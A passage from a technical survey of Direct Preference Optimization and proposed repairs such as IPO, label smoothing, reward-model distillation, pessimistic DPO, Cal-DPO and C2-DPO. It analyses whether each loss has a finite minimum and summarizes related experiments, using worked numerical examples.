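Testing for divergence requires plotting the gap itself and checking whether it keeps growing with the logarithm of training time, although no finite run can prove that it will grow forever. Soudry and colleagues proved this growth for linear models, and their image classifier is consistent with it, since its weight norm rose by about 2.2 on average each time the amount of training doubled. The refusal rates and falling likelihoods are evidence only of displacement.

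Some authors have argued that preferred responses must fall whatever the details of training. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports one such argument, which rests on the KL divergence never being negative. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, the change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \le 0.$$

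So any change to the policy lowers the average log-probability of responses drawn from the reference model. If developers have fine-tuned that model on the preferred responses, these may resemble its typical responses, and their log-probability should then fall too. But the inequality applies to the average over all responses, so it does not guarantee a fall for any particular group. In the running example, the policy (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) lowers the average log-probability by 0.31, although it doubles the probability of $y_w$.

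*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the shape of the loss. In its plot for a reference model that gives $y_w$ a probability of 0.4 and $y_l$ 0.1, the loss is lowest wherever $\pi(y_l)$ is close to zero, almost regardless of $\pi(y_w)$. The slope with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, so at the reference model it is four times as steep for $y_l$ as for $y_w$, and the imbalance grows as $\pi(y_l)$ falls. The paper reports that a real language model also lowers the loss mainly by making the rejected responses less likely, with probability moving to responses outside the data.

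The plot shows why training can succeed without raising the probability of $y_w$, but not why that probability falls, because training changes probabilities only through the network's weights. The loss has equal and opposite slopes with respect to the two log-probabilities, and when each response has its own free score, training on this loss always raises the probability of $y_w$. The asymmetry that Cho and colleagues describe is therefore a property of the loss, while the displacement they measure also depends on the network and the optimizer.

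Measuring how much of the displacement depends on the optimizer alone would require experiments that hold the loss fixed. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses the question in theory. According to its analysis, the push against rejected responses makes errors grow fastest along the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that favours flatter regions of the loss, dampens this growth and so weakens the squeezing effect. If the analysis is right, changing the optimizer would remove part of the displacement, but DPO's objective would be unchanged and would still have no minimum.

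Removing the push against rejected responses would leave something close to supervised fine-tuning, probably with worse results. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO update and measures how each moves the model towards chosen endpoints. Early in training, the half that raises preferred responses moved the model towards these endpoints, and the half that lowers rejected responses moved it away. Later, the half that lowers rejected responses began to affect the model's behaviour outside the training distribution. The paper suggests that this may contribute to DPO's advantage in generalization over supervised fine-tuning.

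## Repairs that set a finite target for the preference gap

DPO's loss on a labelled pair keeps falling as the preference gap widens, so an obvious repair is to use a loss that is lowest at a finite gap. The methods below differ mainly in how they set that target.

### Identity preference optimization

Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the same target for every label. Azar and colleagues derive it from the RLHF objective by replacing a response's reward with its win rate, the probability that a judge prefers it to a response drawn from the distribution $\mu$ that generated the data. The best policy is then

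$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{p^*(y \succ \mu)/\beta}.$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no two implicit rewards can differ by more than 1, even if the judges are unanimous. Suppose the data contains only two responses, equally common, and every judge prefers the first. Half the time a response is compared with a copy of itself, so the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4 and the gap is 1/2. With a uniform reference model, the first response gets a probability of 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 51% at $\beta = 10$. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy near the reference model, which it cannot do for DPO on the same preferences.

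For a single label with preference gap $d$, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\left(d - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The target is 1/2 because each label enters the loss twice, once as a win for $y_w$ with a target of 1 and once as a loss for $y_l$ with a target of 0. In the running example, this target makes $y_w$ 1.65 times as probable as $y_l$ at $\beta = 1$, and 148 times as probable at $\beta = 0.1$. When judges disagree about a pair and a fraction $\hat p$ choose $y_w$, the best gap is $\hat p - 1/2$. If three of four judges choose $y_w$, the best gap is 1/4, which makes $y_w$ 12 times as probable as $y_l$ at $\beta = 0.1$, whereas DPO's minimum requires a ratio of 59,049.

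When each response has its own free parameter, IPO's loss has a minimum on every finite dataset. The loss is a sum of squared distances between the gaps and their targets. The combinations of gaps that policies can produce form a linear subspace, which always contains a point nearest to the targets. This holds whichever response is preferred in each comparison, so the cycle condition isn't needed. The same argument covers log-linear policies with shared parameters, because their gaps are linear in those parameters.

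However, a finite target for the preference gap does not by itself determine the absolute probabilities. At $\beta = 1$, every policy of the form $(1.65t,\, t,\, 1 - 2.65t)$ minimizes the loss of the running example. Azar and colleagues prove that their population loss has a unique minimizer if the data cover exactly the responses to which the reference model gives positive probability. In their counterexample, the data cover only two of three responses, and infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

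"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compares DPO and IPO on problems with no prompt and three possible responses. In one experiment, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each once. A softmax policy with one free score per response was trained for 18,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. DPO converged to always giving A, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when $\beta$ was large. Solving IPO's least-squares problem for these labels gives A, B and C implicit rewards of 1/3, 0 and −1/3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at $\beta = 1$.

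They present another experiment as evidence that DPO drives a response with no wins to zero probability, but it is harder to use because, in the printed dataset, responses A and B have each beaten the other once and C has no comparisons. The uniform policy minimizes both losses on these labels, so the average gradient at that policy is zero for both methods.

### Adding an implied comparison

Fisch and colleagues object that extra evidence can move IPO's scores in the wrong direction. If A beats B and B beats C, IPO sets both gaps to 1/2, which puts A ahead of C by 1. Adding a label in which A beats C, as the first two labels already imply, sets a target of 1/2 for the gap between A and C. The best compromise among the three targets is a gap of 1/3 between A and B and between B and C, so the new label in A's favour reduces its lead over C from 1 to 2/3.

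The effect grows with the number of responses. In Fisch and colleagues' Proposition 7, $n$ responses stand in a fixed order and the data compare either only neighbours or all pairs. In the units used here, the gap between the best and worst responses is $(n-1)/2$ when only neighbours are compared and $(n-1)/n$ when all pairs are. For ten responses, comparing all pairs reduces the gap from 4.5 to 0.9. (Fisch and colleagues write IPO's target as twice this size, which doubles both gaps.) When they solved the three-response problem numerically, the extra label changed IPO's policy considerably but barely affected DPO with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model.

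The equations of Azar and colleagues give a partial answer. Suppose all judges rank A above B above C, and each pair consists of two independent draws from the three responses. The win rates are then 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so the population objective puts A ahead of C by 2/3, the same gap as after the extra label. The same holds for $n$ responses. Under IPO's population objective, then, the full set of comparisons gives the correct gap and the chain makes it too large. The derivation of the sampled loss assumes independent draws, which a dataset that never compares A with C does not have.

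That reply supports the smaller gap, but the policy still depends on which comparisons someone happened to collect. This dependence is a weakness because preference datasets cover very few of the possible pairs.

### Squared and logistic losses in a language model

Azar and colleagues left experiments on language models to later work. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for the squared loss, based on its curvature, and then compares it with the logistic loss on a language model. Where a loss is nearly flat, very different policies have almost the same loss, so a low loss is weak evidence about the policy. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the curvature of the logistic loss at a gap $d$ is $\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)$, which shrinks exponentially as the gap widens. The paper's bound on the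 KL divergence between the best policy and the learned one gets worse as the curvature falls.

The bound requires that the data cover the responses the best policy would give and that the policy class can express the optimum. The squared loss fits a model in which the preference probability rises linearly with the reward difference. Agarwal and colleagues concede that this model is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

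The experiment started with a T5 language model with 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and trained it with each loss. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the resulting summaries with those of the starting model. Quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed under the logistic loss, while under the squared loss it peaked at about the same time but stayed high. The main practical benefit of the squared loss was therefore that it mattered much less when training stopped.

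In the last batch of training, the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$ exceeded its value under the reference model by an average of about 73 with the logistic loss and 4.7 with the squared loss. These differences correspond to factors of about $6 \times 10^{31}$ and 108 in the probability ratio. $\beta$ was 0.1 for the logistic loss, which did best at that value, and 0.5 for the squared loss, which was not sensitive to the choice. At $\beta = 0.5$, this version of the squared loss has its minimum where the log-ratio exceeds its reference value by 2, so the final average was more than twice the target. Although the loss has a minimum for each pair, a network with shared weights may not reach it.

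The preferred and rejected responses both lost probability under either loss, though much less under the squared one. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement, and is expected of a loss that sets only the ratio between two probabilities.

*Online* IPO, which *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) suggests as a direction for further work, might limit that freedom. Online IPO keeps the squared loss and regresses the gap onto half the difference between the two preference probabilities, which is again $p - 1/2$, but it draws the pairs from a distribution that depends on the current policy. A response that has become common would then appear in comparisons, but the method would need a judge throughout training.

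### Smoothed and soft labels

Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss but gives some weight to the opposite label. Writing $\ell(d) = \log(1+e^{-d})$ for the DPO loss on a pair, and $\varepsilon$ for an assumed error rate between 0 and 1/2, the smoothed loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-d) = \ell(d) + \varepsilon d.$$

Its slope is zero where $\sigma(d) = 1-\varepsilon$, so the best gap is

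$$d = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

According to *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Mitchell introduced this method in 2023 as conservative DPO. *DARC* (2026), which studies disagreement among judges, implements it as a training-time alternative to its own method.

Smoothing gives every arrow in the dataset's graph of labels a reverse arrow with a small weight. Every arrow then lies on a cycle, so the loss has a minimum. Because this minimum exists with free parameters, one also exists for log-linear policies. As with IPO, the preference gaps do not determine the total probability of each connected group of responses.

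The minimum can still be extreme. An error rate of 10% gives a gap of 2.20, which makes $y_w$ 9 times as probable as $y_l$ at $\beta = 1$ and about 3.5 billion times as probable at $\beta = 0.1$. In the running example, the correct gap is $\log 3$, which requires $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the share of judges who would have chosen $y_l$. We can't determine that share from the single label, and other pairs would need different values of $\varepsilon$. The objection about implied comparisons also applies to smoothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding the label in which A beats C reduces the gap between them from 4.39 to 3.27.

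One might think that the minimum comes from admitting that labels can be wrong. It doesn't. If a label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the exact likelihood of the recorded label gives the loss

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)\big].$$

On one pair, this loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling towards $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ as the gap widens and never reaches it. *Provably Robust DPO* replaces it with an upper bound, using Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm inside the average. This bound is the smoothed loss, which does have a minimum at a finite gap. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) repeats the derivation.

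Another correction, robust DPO, subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(d) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,d.$$

This has no lower bound at all on a single pair. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the four losses compare as follows.

| Preference gap | DPO | Smoothed | Exact noisy likelihood | Robust DPO |
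|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2.20 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.198 | −0.169 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.111 | −0.618 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.105 | −1.250 |

Robust DPO makes the divergence worse when each pair has only one label. The push to widen the gap never fades, so the gap eventually grows in proportion to training time rather than to its logarithm. This happens for any $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2, the range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests covers most real annotation noise. On a pair with many labels, the loss has a minimum if the less popular response wins more than a share $\varepsilon$ of them. The correction removes the bias from label noise on average, which is a sensible aim when each pair has plenty of labels.

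Soft labels replace the assumed error rate with information about each pair. If $\hat p$ is the fraction of judges who choose $y_w$, or a model's estimate of the probability that a judge would, the best gap is $\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$. In the running example, a soft label of 3/4 gives the correct gap of $\log 3$, and the minimizers are $(3t,\, t,\, 1-4t)$. Repeated labels give a finite gap only if the judges disagree. A model's estimate can avoid this problem by staying strictly between 0 and 1.

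*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) warns that a policy can fit the labels well and still be poor. In its illustration, conservative DPO reproduces the data distribution accurately, but its most probable response has low reward. The reference model can cause this. If it makes $y_l$ twenty times as probable as $y_w$, then a gap of $\log 9$ at $\beta = 1$ still leaves $y_l$ more than twice as probable. DPO would keep widening the gap and eventually make $y_w$ more probable than $y_l$.

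### Distilling a reward model

Reward-model distillation takes the target for each pair from an explicit reward model $r$. Fisch and colleagues train the policy to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - d(x,y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $d$ is the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The best gap on a pair is the difference between the two explicit rewards. Neither response needs a label, because the reward model can score any text, and developers can compute all the scores once before training starts.

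With free parameters, the loss always has a minimum of zero, because the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ matches every reward difference. This removes the objection about implied comparisons. If the reward model scores A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C, its target for A and C is 2, so adding that pair doesn't change the optimal policy. Fisch and colleagues treat IPO as the special case in which the preferred response has a reward of 1 and the rejected one 0. But in this chain, B has a reward of 0 when paired with A and 1 when paired with C. Because a response's reward can vary between pairs, the targets can conflict.

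Distillation also determines the absolute probabilities under the assumptions of their Theorem 1: the reference model gives every response a positive probability, the reward is finite and deterministic, and the training distribution covers every pair of responses to every prompt. Any policy that minimizes the distillation loss then also maximizes the KL-penalized reward objective, for every $\beta > 0$. The theorem does not assume the Bradley-Terry model.

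The argument needs only enough comparisons to connect all the responses, not every pair, because these already fix every ratio between the responses' probabilities. The reward model can supply such comparisons without a judge, but a language model has far too many possible responses to connect. Fisch and colleagues suggest reusing the preference data for distillation, which leaves the level of the probabilities as undetermined as before. Their Proposition 6 gives the best probability of $y_l$ only for a fixed probability of $y_w$.

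The squared distance is one choice among several. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) also considers the KL divergence between the preference probabilities that the explicit and implicit rewards imply. This loss is minimized when the implicit reward difference $d$ equals the explicit reward difference $b$. As $b$ goes to infinity, the target probability becomes 1 and the loss becomes the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(d)$, so DPO on a single label is distillation from a teacher with an infinite reward difference. A constant $b = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ gives label smoothing, up to a term that does not depend on the policy.

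### Tests of distillation

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on Reddit summaries, using preference data deliberately biased by length. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and relabelled all the pairs with it, so they could later measure success by the oracle's scores. The oracle scored the longer summary higher in 61% of the pairs. They then built training sets of 30,000 examples from these pairs, varying the share won by the longer summary from 0.2 to 0.8. Training on a set with a low share biases the model towards short summaries, even though the oracle does not favour them.

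The experiments compared DPO and IPO with distillation from a single reward model and from an ensemble of five, each trained on a subset of the data with a different length bias. For each small batch of training examples, the ensemble loss uses whichever reward model is closest to the policy, and a further penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. All the policies and reward models started from the same small model, PaLM 2-XS.

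When longer summaries were preferred in at most half the pairs, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When they were preferred in more than 60% of pairs, distillation from a single model did best. Adding only the penalty to DPO gave no advantage over the distillation methods, which suggests to Fisch and colleagues that distillation itself matters.

A finite gap cannot fully explain the ensemble's better result, because IPO also has one and still lost. The ensemble also benefited from its designers knowing which bias to vary. Policies trained on data that favoured short summaries mostly matched reward models trained on data that favoured long ones. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. The comparison also provides little evidence about DPO's collapse in long runs, because each method's checkpoint and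 $\beta$ were chosen using a validation set.

Without an artificial bias, the differences were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble version won 65.8% of comparisons against the starting model, distillation from a single reward model won 65.6%, and DPO won 64.2%. In direct comparisons, the ensemble beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%. Single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of their comparisons with each other, and the rest were ties. On ordinary data, then, plain distillation had no measurable advantage over a well-tuned DPO.

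An outside test gave a similar result. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, trained Phi-3-Mini on Reddit summaries and tested it on 1,000 news articles, with GPT-4o as the judge. The ensemble version lost to human-written summaries 54.4% of the time, compared with 58.5% for DPO. Nath and colleagues object that the ensemble must be constructed carefully, which limits its practical use. Their own method did slightly better, losing 52.8% of the time, but it applies the squared loss to a separate reward output of the network and sets no finite target for the ratio between the policy's probabilities.

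## Repairs that tie the policy to the reference model

A finite target for the preference gap does not determine the total probability of the two labelled responses. Other methods add a term or a constraint that depends on the probabilities themselves. For the running example, with its single label and $\beta = 1$, we check whether each method lets some softmax policy attain a minimum and whether its loss determines all three probabilities. Several methods do only one of these.

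### Pessimistic DPO

Fisch and colleagues add to the DPO loss a KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, with a weight $\gamma > 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pDPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

This version of the KL divergence, the forward KL, averages over the reference model's responses, so it goes to infinity when the probability of any response that the reference model can produce goes to zero. The reward objective behind DPO uses the KL with the two distributions in the opposite order. That version stays finite in this case (it is 0.46 for the policy (2/3, 0, 1/3)), so adding it to the DPO loss would not give the same guarantee.

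If the prompt has finitely many responses and each has its own free score, the loss with the forward KL attains a minimum for every positive $\gamma$ on every finite dataset, however the responses are labeled. Because the DPO loss is never negative, any policy whose total loss is no higher than the reference model's has a forward KL of at most the reference model's DPO loss divided by $\gamma$. These policies form a closed set that stays a positive distance from the boundary, so the loss attains its minimum there, as in the earlier proofs. The minimizer is unique because the forward KL is strictly convex in the scores, apart from a shift common to all of them.

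To find the minimizer, note that the forward KL is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of negative log-probabilities. Several of the methods below also add such a sum, with different weights, so it saves work to solve the general case once. Let the penalty be $-q_w \log \pi(y_w) - q_l \log \pi(y_l) - q_u \log \pi(y_u)$, and let $Q$ be the total of the three weights. Setting the slope with respect to each score to zero gives

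$$Q\,\pi(y_w) = q_w + h, \qquad Q\,\pi(y_l) = q_l - h, \qquad Q\,\pi(y_u) = q_u,$$

where $h = \pi(y_l)/(\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l))$ is the strength of the DPO update.

For the forward KL, all three weights are $\gamma/3$. The last equation then gives $\pi(y_u) = 1/3$, and the other two make $y_w$ exactly $1 + 3/\gamma$ times as probable as $y_l$.

| $\gamma$ | $\pi(y_w)$ | $\pi(y_l)$ | $\pi(y_u)$ | $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ |
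|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.377 | 0.290 | 0.333 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.646 | 0.021 | 0.333 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 0.664 | 0.002 | 0.333 | 301 |

The unlabelled response keeps its reference probability whatever the weight. In larger datasets with free scores, every group of responses linked by comparisons keeps the total probability it had under the reference model. These totals are the only thing the preference gaps don't determine.

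The row for $\gamma = 1.5$ matches the solution of the reward objective only because of two coincidences. The weight suits judges who prefer $y_w$ three times out of four, a rate nobody could learn from one label, and the hidden reward of $y_u$ makes its best probability equal to its reference probability. If $y_u$ were gibberish with a reward of −5, the best policy would give it a probability of 0.2%, while pessimistic DPO would still give it a third. Keeping unlabelled responses at their reference probabilities is a good rule only if those probabilities were already sensible.

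The optimum can also be extreme. In their summarization experiments, Fisch and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, and 0.1 was one of the values they tried for $\beta$. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the minimizer in the running example makes $y_w$ about $4 \times 10^{14}$ times as probable as $y_l$.

The name "pessimistic" comes from an interpretation of the penalty. A pessimistic learner considers a set of plausible reward functions and picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference model. In pessimistic DPO, the set contains every implicit reward whose DPO loss is nearly as low as possible, and the method selects the corresponding policy with the smallest forward KL. In the example with $\gamma = 1$, the minimizer has a DPO loss of 0.223, and no other policy with a loss that low is as close to the reference model. Fisch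 and colleagues reason that sending rewards towards infinity barely lowers the loss beyond a certain point, so the set also contains finite rewards, which the penalty favours. They define the set by how far each loss is above the minimum DPO loss, but with this single label the loss has no minimum, so the definition must use the infimum instead.

With shared parameters, $y_u$ need not keep its exact probability. The penalized loss still has a minimum over log-linear policies, because the forward KL grows without bound as the parameters move in any direction that changes the policy. For a neural network, the penalty still keeps all probabilities away from zero, but the network may be able to approach the best policy without ever reaching it.

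### The same penalty on the labelled pair alone

A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so in practice the forward KL must be estimated. Sampling responses from the reference model and penalizing $-\log \pi(y)$ on them gives the right value on average. For their theoretical analysis, Fisch and colleagues assume that the labelled responses are such samples and compute the penalty only on them.

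In the running example this means a weight $g$ on the log-probability of $y_w$, the same weight on that of $y_l$, and none on that of $y_u$. The third equation above then requires $\pi(y_u) = 0$, which no softmax policy can satisfy. The loss keeps falling as $y_u$ loses probability, and the policy approaches

$$\pi(y_w) = \frac{1+g}{1+2g}, \qquad \pi(y_l) = \frac{g}{1+2g}, \qquad \pi(y_u) = 0.$$

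At $g = 0.1$ the limit is (0.917, 0.083, 0). The preference gap is now finite and the limit is unique, but the loss still does not attain a minimum. The unlabelled response's probability now goes to zero, whereas under plain DPO that response could receive almost all the probability. In a language model, the corresponding limit would produce only the responses in the dataset, including the rejected ones.

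The estimate fails because two samples can cover at most two of the three responses. Drawing fresh samples from the reference model at every step would produce $y_u$ a third of the time and restore the full penalty on average. Any fixed sample from a language model leaves out nearly everything the model could write.

Proposition 5 of Fisch and colleagues gives the best probability of $y_l$ when that of $y_w$ is held fixed. If $\alpha > 1$ is the weight on the DPO loss, with a weight of $\beta$ on the penalty, then

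$$\log \pi(y_l) = \log \pi(y_w) + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\alpha - 1),$$

unless this would bring the two probabilities above 1 in total, in which case $y_l$ gets whatever $y_w$ leaves. The preference gap is therefore $\log(\alpha-1)$, a constant target as in identity preference optimization, although the loss rises less steeply than a squared loss far from the target. If $\alpha$ were 1 or less, the penalty would outweigh the preference and $y_l$ would take all the remaining probability.

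The paper states two limits on this analysis, and both affect the example. It computes the KL term only over responses in the preference data, and it optimizes the probability ratios directly, not jointly through the model's parameters. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\pi(y_w)$ fixed at 0.6, the proposition gives $y_l$ a probability of 0.067 and leaves a third for $y_u$. But 0.6 was arbitrary, and when both probabilities can move, the policy approaches (0.917, 0.083, 0), where the cap binds and $y_w$ is 11 times as probable as $y_l$ instead of 9. Fisch and colleagues describe pessimistic DPO as having a finite optimum, unlike DPO. The estimated penalty gives only the gap a finite optimum, while the full forward KL gives the whole policy one too.

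### A supervised term on preferred responses

A more common addition is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses, $-\eta \log \pi(y_w)$, with a weight $\eta > 0$. Cho and colleagues attribute this combination to three groups, led respectively by Adler, Liu and Pang, who published it in 2024 to stop preferred responses from losing probability.

The term favors policies that give $y_w$ more probability. The policies (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.009, 0.0009, 0.9901) had the same DPO loss of 0.0953, but with $\eta = 1$ their losses are 0.20 and 4.81. The loss still has no minimum. The weights are now $(\eta, 0, 0)$, and the second equation above could hold only if $\pi(y_l)$ were negative. Both parts of the loss are positive for every softmax policy, and both tend to zero as the probability of $y_w$ approaches 1. So the infimum is zero, and the policy approaches (1, 0,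 0) without reaching it.

The supervised term can even remove a minimum that the DPO loss had. If three judges choose $y_w$ and one chooses $y_l$, plain DPO attains its minimum at any policy $(3t, t, 1-4t)$. Once a supervised term is added for the winner of each comparison, moving probability from $y_u$ to the labelled responses lowers the loss, so the policy drifts towards $(3/4, 1/4, 0)$ and the loss no longer has a minimum. The supervised term would guarantee a minimum only if every possible response had won at least once.

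Cho and colleagues point out that the supervised term amounts to a forward KL from the distribution of preferred responses to the policy. This explains the difference from pessimistic DPO, because a forward KL penalizes low policy probability only on responses that its first distribution can produce, and a dataset of preferred responses contains neither $y_l$ nor $y_u$.

Their own objection is that the supervised term dominates. DPO's push on $y_w$ fades as the gap widens, while the supervised push stays at $\eta$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, the supervised push is 20 times as strong at the start of training and never less than 10 times as strong. Contour plots in the paper show a loss much like DPO's at $\eta = 0.1$, a sensible shape at $\eta = 1$ and an extreme one at $\eta = 10$. The weight affects how training proceeds, but the loss is lowest at (1, 0, 0) for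 every positive $\eta$.

### Changes inside the logistic loss

DPO-Positive, from the group led by Pal, applies a penalty only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. As Cho and colleagues write it, the loss for one label is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\pi(y_w) - \hat r_\pi(y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0, -\hat r_\pi(y_w)\big)\Big), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

This loss equals the DPO loss as long as $y_w$ keeps at least its reference probability of 1/3. It therefore also has no minimum, and it doesn't determine how far above 1/3 the probability of $y_w$ should be. For example, the policies (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and (1/3, 1/30, 19/30) both have a loss of 0.0953.

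When the probability of $y_w$ is below 1/3, the penalty raises the loss, but lowering the probability of $y_l$ further can cancel the increase. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy (0.009, 0.0009, 0.9901) has a loss of 1.55. If the probability of $y_l$ then falls from 0.0009 to 0.000024, the loss returns to 0.0953, while the probability of $y_w$ is still 0.009. So the loss still approaches zero near every policy $(p, 0, 1-p)$ with $p > 0$, and the answer to both questions is no. The penalty does change the gradient. While active, it multiplies the push on $y_w$ by $1+\lambda$ and leaves the push on $y_l$ unchanged.

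Cho and colleagues instead propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces $\pi(y_l)$ in the ratio between the two labelled responses with the mixture $m\,\pi(y_l) + (1-m)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, where $m$ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture cannot fall below $(1-m)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, so after a certain point only raising $\pi(y_w)$ can lower the loss. They prove that for a single pair the minimizing policy gives $y_w$ probability 1 and $y_l$ probability 0. A softmax policy can again only approach this minimum. In the example with $m = 1/2$, the loss tends to 0.154 as the policy approaches (1, 0, 0). A second theorem, more useful for actual runs, shows that if training starts at the reference model and every step lowers the loss, $\pi(y_w)$ never falls below $1-m$ times its reference probability. In the example, this lower bound is 1/6.

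*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's term in the preference gap, $\hat r_\pi(y_l)$, by $\Delta$, the difference between the scores that a reward model gives the two responses on a scale of length 1. When the scores are nearly equal, the loss gives the policy little incentive to lower the rejected response's probability. When $\Delta$ is below 1, scaling both probabilities down by the same factor raises the loss instead of leaving it unchanged. With $\Delta = 1/2$, the loss is 0.18 for the policy (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and 1.07 for (0.009, 0.0009, 0.9901).

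Lan and colleagues derive the factor by adding the negative logarithm of a prior to the DPO loss. The prior is meant to express what one believes about the rewards before seeing the label. But the added term tends to zero as the probability of $y_l$ tends to zero, and the DPO loss approaches its infimum in the same limit. For $\Delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, the combined loss therefore still approaches zero near every policy $(p, 0, 1-p)$ with positive $p$.

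### Cal-DPO

Cal-DPO, from a group led by Xiao, sets a separate target for each labelled response. Asadi and colleagues describe its loss as the DPO loss plus two squared terms. These would ideally pull each implicit reward towards the true reward, but because the true rewards are unknown, the method uses 1/2 for every preferred response and −1/2 for every rejected one:

$$\big(\hat r_\pi(y_w) - \tfrac12\big)^2 + \big(\hat r_\pi(y_l) + \tfrac12\big)^2.$$

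In the example at $\beta = 1$, the squared terms alone have their minimum at the policy (0.55, 0.20, 0.25). Asadi and colleagues note that dropping the DPO term gives almost exactly SPPO, another published method. The DPO term widens the gap between the implicit rewards a little, and the combined loss has its minimum where they are 0.613 and −0.613, which gives the policy (0.62, 0.18, 0.20). The answer to both questions is therefore yes for Cal-DPO.

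This depends on whether a probability distribution can meet the targets. At $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward of 1/2 requires $y_w$ to be 148 times as probable as under the reference model, but a response whose reference probability is 1/3 can at most triple in probability. The loss then keeps falling as $y_u$ loses probability, so it has no minimum. Long responses from a language model have such small reference probabilities that a distribution can usually meet the targets.

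The targets also don't depend on how good the responses are. Every preferred response gets the same target, whether its judges were nearly indifferent or nearly unanimous. The uniform target of identity preference optimization has the same weakness.

### The constraints of C2-DPO

Asadi and colleagues had traced the open level to a single equation for two unknown probabilities, and C2-DPO supplies a second equation. For an increasing function $\varphi$, it requires

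$$\varphi(\pi(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi(y_l)) = \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)) + \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)).$$

If one probability rises, the other must fall. Any policy that satisfies the constraint and widens the gap therefore makes $y_w$ more probable and $y_l$ less probable than the reference model does, so the two probabilities cannot both decline.

They try two choices of $\varphi$. The identity function keeps the total probability of the pair fixed. In the example, the total stays at 2/3 and $y_u$ stays at 1/3, as under the full forward KL. But the DPO loss keeps decreasing as more of the 2/3 moves to $y_w$, so the policy approaches (2/3, 0, 1/3) without reaching it, and there is still no minimum.

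The logarithm keeps the product of the two probabilities fixed, here at 1/9, so the two implicit rewards must sum to zero. This does bound the gap, because the probability of $y_l$ can shrink only by the same factor that the probability of $y_w$ grows, and the latter cannot exceed 1. The DPO loss pushes the pair as far as the constraint permits, to (0.873, 0.127, 0), where $y_u$ has probability zero. Again, no softmax policy attains this limit.

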